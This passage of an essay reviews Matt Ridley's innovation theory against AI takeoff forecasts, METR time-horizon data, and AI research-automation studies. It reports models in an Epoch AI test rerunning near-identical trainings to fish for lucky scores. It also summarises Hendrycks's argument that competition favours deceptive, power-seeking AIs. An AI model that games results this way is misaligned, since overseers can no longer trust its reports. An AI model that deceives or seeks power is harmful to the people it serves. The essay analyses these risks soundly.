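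Ridley expects driverless cars to disappoint by about 2030 and to bring rapid change only in the 2040s. Neither date has arrived. He thought being able to fall asleep at the wheel was "a fair way off". Chace objected in 2020 that the technology might need a few more years before general release, "but not decades". Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was already carrying some passengers without a driver in a pilot service.

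Chace has turned out to be right about taxis in some American cities. Waymo was open to the public in 14 of them by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October the company announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. Its paid trips doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026. The published figure has hardly changed since then, as FutureSearch points out, and in November a spokesperson still gave it as "over half a million".

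In California, which publishes more detail, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This followed a weak summer, which coincided with a halt to freeway driving of more than two months. From July to September, the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, and remote staff had to help a stopped car about four times per hundred rides. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so Ridley could still be right that driverless cars will not change most people's travel until the 2040s, but the disappointment he expected by 2030 looks less likely, at least for taxis.

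The book treats Libra, a digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019, as a sign of things to come. Regulators objected, Facebook's partners began to leave, and the project, by then called Diem, sold its assets in early 2022 without ever launching. Ridley's wider idea still has some support, because other companies' stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, have grown into a large business, and Congress passed a law to regulate them in 2025. He was more cautious about blockchain in general, saying in the lecture that it had "hardly begun to disappoint us".

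Ridley's longest-range forecast is that computing will dominate the next half-century less than people expect. He bases this on the history of transport. Between 1900 and 1950, engineers developed cars, aeroplanes, helicopters and rockets, while the telephone stayed much the same. Futurists in the 1950s therefore expected jet packs and routine space travel, but transport ran into diminishing returns, and computing and communication changed rapidly instead. Ridley thinks these might now slow down in the same way. The forecast can't be fully tested until about 2070, but the rise of AI since 2020 counts against it.

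## What gradual innovation implies for a sudden AI takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Ridley's book does not discuss how long it might take, so readers have to infer what the theory implies about takeoff.

People also disagree about what counts as fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Many people now call a takeoff fast if institutions have no time to respond while it happens, which on most accounts means days to months.

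In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is still much faster than today, when world output takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build very powerful AI, and change the economy with it, before anybody built overwhelmingly powerful AI.

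A takeoff could pass this test and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. Three years before it matches the output of all human workers, it produces only about 4 per cent as much as they do. The economy then grows by roughly 7 per cent, 20 per cent and 50 per cent in successive years, and doubles in the next. With a little ordinary growth added, this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

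A discontinuity is a jump in some measure to far above its earlier trend. A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity if the trend is steep enough.

### The inference from the book

According to Ridley's theory, past technologies developed gradually and through many people's work. AI is also a technology, so by this argument it should keep improving gradually, and no single project should leap far ahead of everybody else.

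The economist Amar Bhidé argued much the same in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* (2024). He wrote that technologies from steam engines to mRNA vaccines evolve through a "protracted, massively multiplayer game", and that experts who compare the risks of AI to nuclear annihilation ignore this.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if the methods improve quickly.

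*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out that doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to redesign anything. It also argued that AI could speed up AI research inside a company before the wider economy had adopted it. This second point matters more for takeoff. The spread of electric motors depended on thousands of owners replacing their factories, but an AI that does AI research only has to be adopted by the company that built it.

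### Smooth progress can be fast

Even if AI improves without jumps, it may improve very quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had earlier put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025, and noted that the faster progress had not involved "any very large jumps".

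| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Components on a chip (Moore's law) | 24 months | 1.4-fold |
| Time horizon, historical trend | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time horizon, 2025 | about 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
| Time horizon, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Ridley treats Moore's law as a model of gradual progress. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows about sixfold in five years. AI time horizons would grow 100,000-fold over the same period if the latest trend lasted. AI progress could therefore be just as smooth and still give institutions very little time to respond.

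The time horizon is an imperfect measure, though its growth rate is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis, while one plausible kind of error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30, so a model's horizon can rise from 2 to 30 minutes with a modest gain in ability. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) reports that the leading horizon rose from 4 minutes in 2023 to 40 minutes in 2024, almost exactly the range in which the measure exaggerates progress. The later rise to about 6 hours in 2025 was harder to achieve.

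The larger doubt is whether the trend extends to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, but judgment is harder to train this way.

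### How often technologies jump

Testing Ridley's claim that innovation is "nearly always" gradual requires counting the exceptions. AI Impacts tried to count them across 37 technological trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, measuring each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. The researchers found ten events that clearly exceeded a century of progress at the earlier pace, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. They looked partly where people already suspected a jump, so the count doesn't show how common jumps are in technology generally, but it does show that large ones happen.

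Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. The Nagasaki bomb weighed under five tonnes and released as much energy as about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons equalled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy per kilogram of explosive. They did not clearly improve on the earlier trend in energy per dollar. Ridley defines innovation partly by affordability, so by his measure the bomb might hardly count as a jump, despite its destructive power.

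The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is also among the ten. Aircraft had been improving since 1903, but they did not make ocean crossings any faster until one could fly the whole way. Gradual progress in one measure then caused a jump in another.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied the sources of gains in AI training efficiency. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed individual improvements from small models and retrained the models, they found that these improvements together explained less than a tenfold gain. The researchers could eventually account for a gain of about 6,900-fold. Most of it came from one change, which was replacing LSTMs, networks that read text one word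 at a time, with transformers, which process the words of a passage in parallel.

This counts against the view that progress is a sum of small steps. But the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so it increased gradually as companies trained larger models in the years after Google researchers published the design in 2017. The design also recombined existing ideas, since its central component, attention, was already used in translation programs.

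Smaller improvements are common too. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One of the deeper contributions, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, which is a substantial gain for a single idea but still far from a takeoff.

### When the technology improves itself

Ridley's book gives an example of a technology that helps to improve itself. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper, and cheaper coal made the next engines cheaper to build and run. This feedback continued for more than a century without a sudden leap, because each round required people to dig mines and build machines. A fast AI takeoff would therefore need feedback that is both strong and quick.

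Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks AI will speed up its own development. Human researchers produced all past progress, and their brains stayed much the same. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), he imagined AI researchers who need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. The calculation ignores physical limits and the time it takes to build a chip factory, but it explains why he distrusts extrapolation from the past.

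Yudkowsky has also compared AI to the first nuclear reactor. An hour before its reaction became self-sustaining, the reactor was already almost good enough, as Christiano's argument would predict. But a small change to it then made a very large difference, because a reaction grows if each fission causes slightly more than one further fission on average, and dies away if each causes slightly fewer.

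The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, replied that useful innovations are mostly small and widely spread. A project normally gets most of its improvements by buying or copying them from others. To take off alone, an AI would have to find improvements faster than the rest of the world combined. Hanson's view of innovation is close to Ridley's, but it depends on the rest of the world remaining a comparable source of ideas. That would stop being true if one company had the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers and its rivals did not.

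Whether AI progress accelerates depends on whether AI's ability to find new ideas grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Suppose a doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research, it will take three-quarters as long as the last one, and progress will accelerate. If it requires three times as much, it will take 50 per cent longer, and progress will slow down.

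### AI doing AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

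*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from a newsletter named after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports a similar result. AI agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected their answers.

AI can still speed up research that people direct. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. The study was a pilot with one well-defined task, a kind that suits AI unusually well.

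METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI might account for 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and had no decisive evidence about the cause. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

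The AI Futures Project nevertheless relied mainly on this report when it moved its forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the acceleration they now infer from METR's report had a chance of under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. That is a good reason to change the model, but also to be wary of its next prediction.

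The forecaster Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Extra research labour has helped so far without a matching acceleration in computing power, which counts against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour useless. The shortage may still limit progress later, especially if the best new methods, like the transformer, show their full value only in larger training runs. Davidson concludes that it "could go either way".

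Other forecasts differ less than the arguments might suggest. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance at more than 50 per cent.

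According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If such a system then doubled world output in a year, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast by his 2018 test, since output has come nowhere near doubling in the past four years.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

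Mathematics gives a first look at what AI research might be like if AI did most of it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every method of solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) dates the discovery of the core algorithm by Anthropic's model to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its result. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. VP ≠ VNP means that a quantity called the permanent, unlike the similar-looking determinant, has no efficient formula made of additions and multiplications.

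Two laboratories reached the same results within days or weeks of each other, which is simultaneous invention of the kind Ridley describes. They had similar models and computing power and the same published mathematics, so neither was indispensable.

The results were also abrupt. VP ≠ VNP had been open since the late 1970s. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Claude and Levent Alpöge with resolving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. METR's trend shows no comparable jump. Getting most of the way to solving such a problem, like getting most of the way across an ocean, earns little reward, so steady improvement in ability can go unnoticed until several famous problems are solved within a few months.

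Unlike most inventions, a proof needs no slow adoption. Once a computer has checked it, other mathematicians can rely on it the same day. Some of the work Ridley calls perspiration still follows, but it takes much less time than Carl Bosch needed. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler refutations within days. Anthropic used Claude to cut the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

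A better way of training AI is only partly like a proof. A company can copy it into its next model without rebuilding anything, but must first find out whether it works by running expensive experiments and judging noisy results honestly. Epoch AI found these abilities lacking in its test.

### Rival laboratories and rival AIs

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which seems to fit poorly with Ridley's bottom-up account. Anthropic said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and such secrecy prevents the exchange that Ridley's recombination depends on. The field still draws on published research and on tools from thousands of people elsewhere, and the matching proofs suggest that the leaders are close together. In 2018 Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread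 across many. Progress since then has been closer to a continuous acceleration within a few small groups.

Ridley's later comments are more about danger than speed. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), he said he was "spooked" by the chance that AI's false statements would enter the training data of later models and multiply. He doubted this would happen and worried more about bad policy.

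Ridley has since argued that rivalry will keep AI in check. "It's not it. It's them," he told a London conference, according to the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley: We're using the wrong pronouns for AI*. He expects "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI". He argues that viruses and great white sharks have not taken over the world because each faces competitors, and he thinks the same will hold for AI. "Use an AI to catch an AI" is his slogan in McBride's *New Podcast*.

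This argument depends on the book's claim that innovation is gradual. Rivals can check one another only while they are roughly equal. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a rival with a six-month lead has a time horizon about three times as long. If feedback strengthened, the same six-month lead would produce a larger gap.

Competition may also fail to protect people even when it stops any one AI from dominating. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, accepts the comparison with evolution but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and companies and armies under pressure will prefer those that get results with the least human supervision. Over time, in his view, this favours systems that acquire power, deceive people when it helps, and put their own spread ahead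 of human interests.

Some examples from ecology support Hendrycks. Sailors from several competing nations had hunted the great auk to extinction by the middle of the nineteenth century, though none of those nations ever controlled the North Atlantic. Ridley's examples of sharks and viruses are reassuring because humans are good at defending themselves against both. Among AIs much more capable than people, humans might be in the auk's position and would need some of those AIs to be reliably on their side. Hendrycks therefore wants developers to work on the systems' goals and governments to restrain the competition, whereas Ridley expects competition to provide much of the safety.
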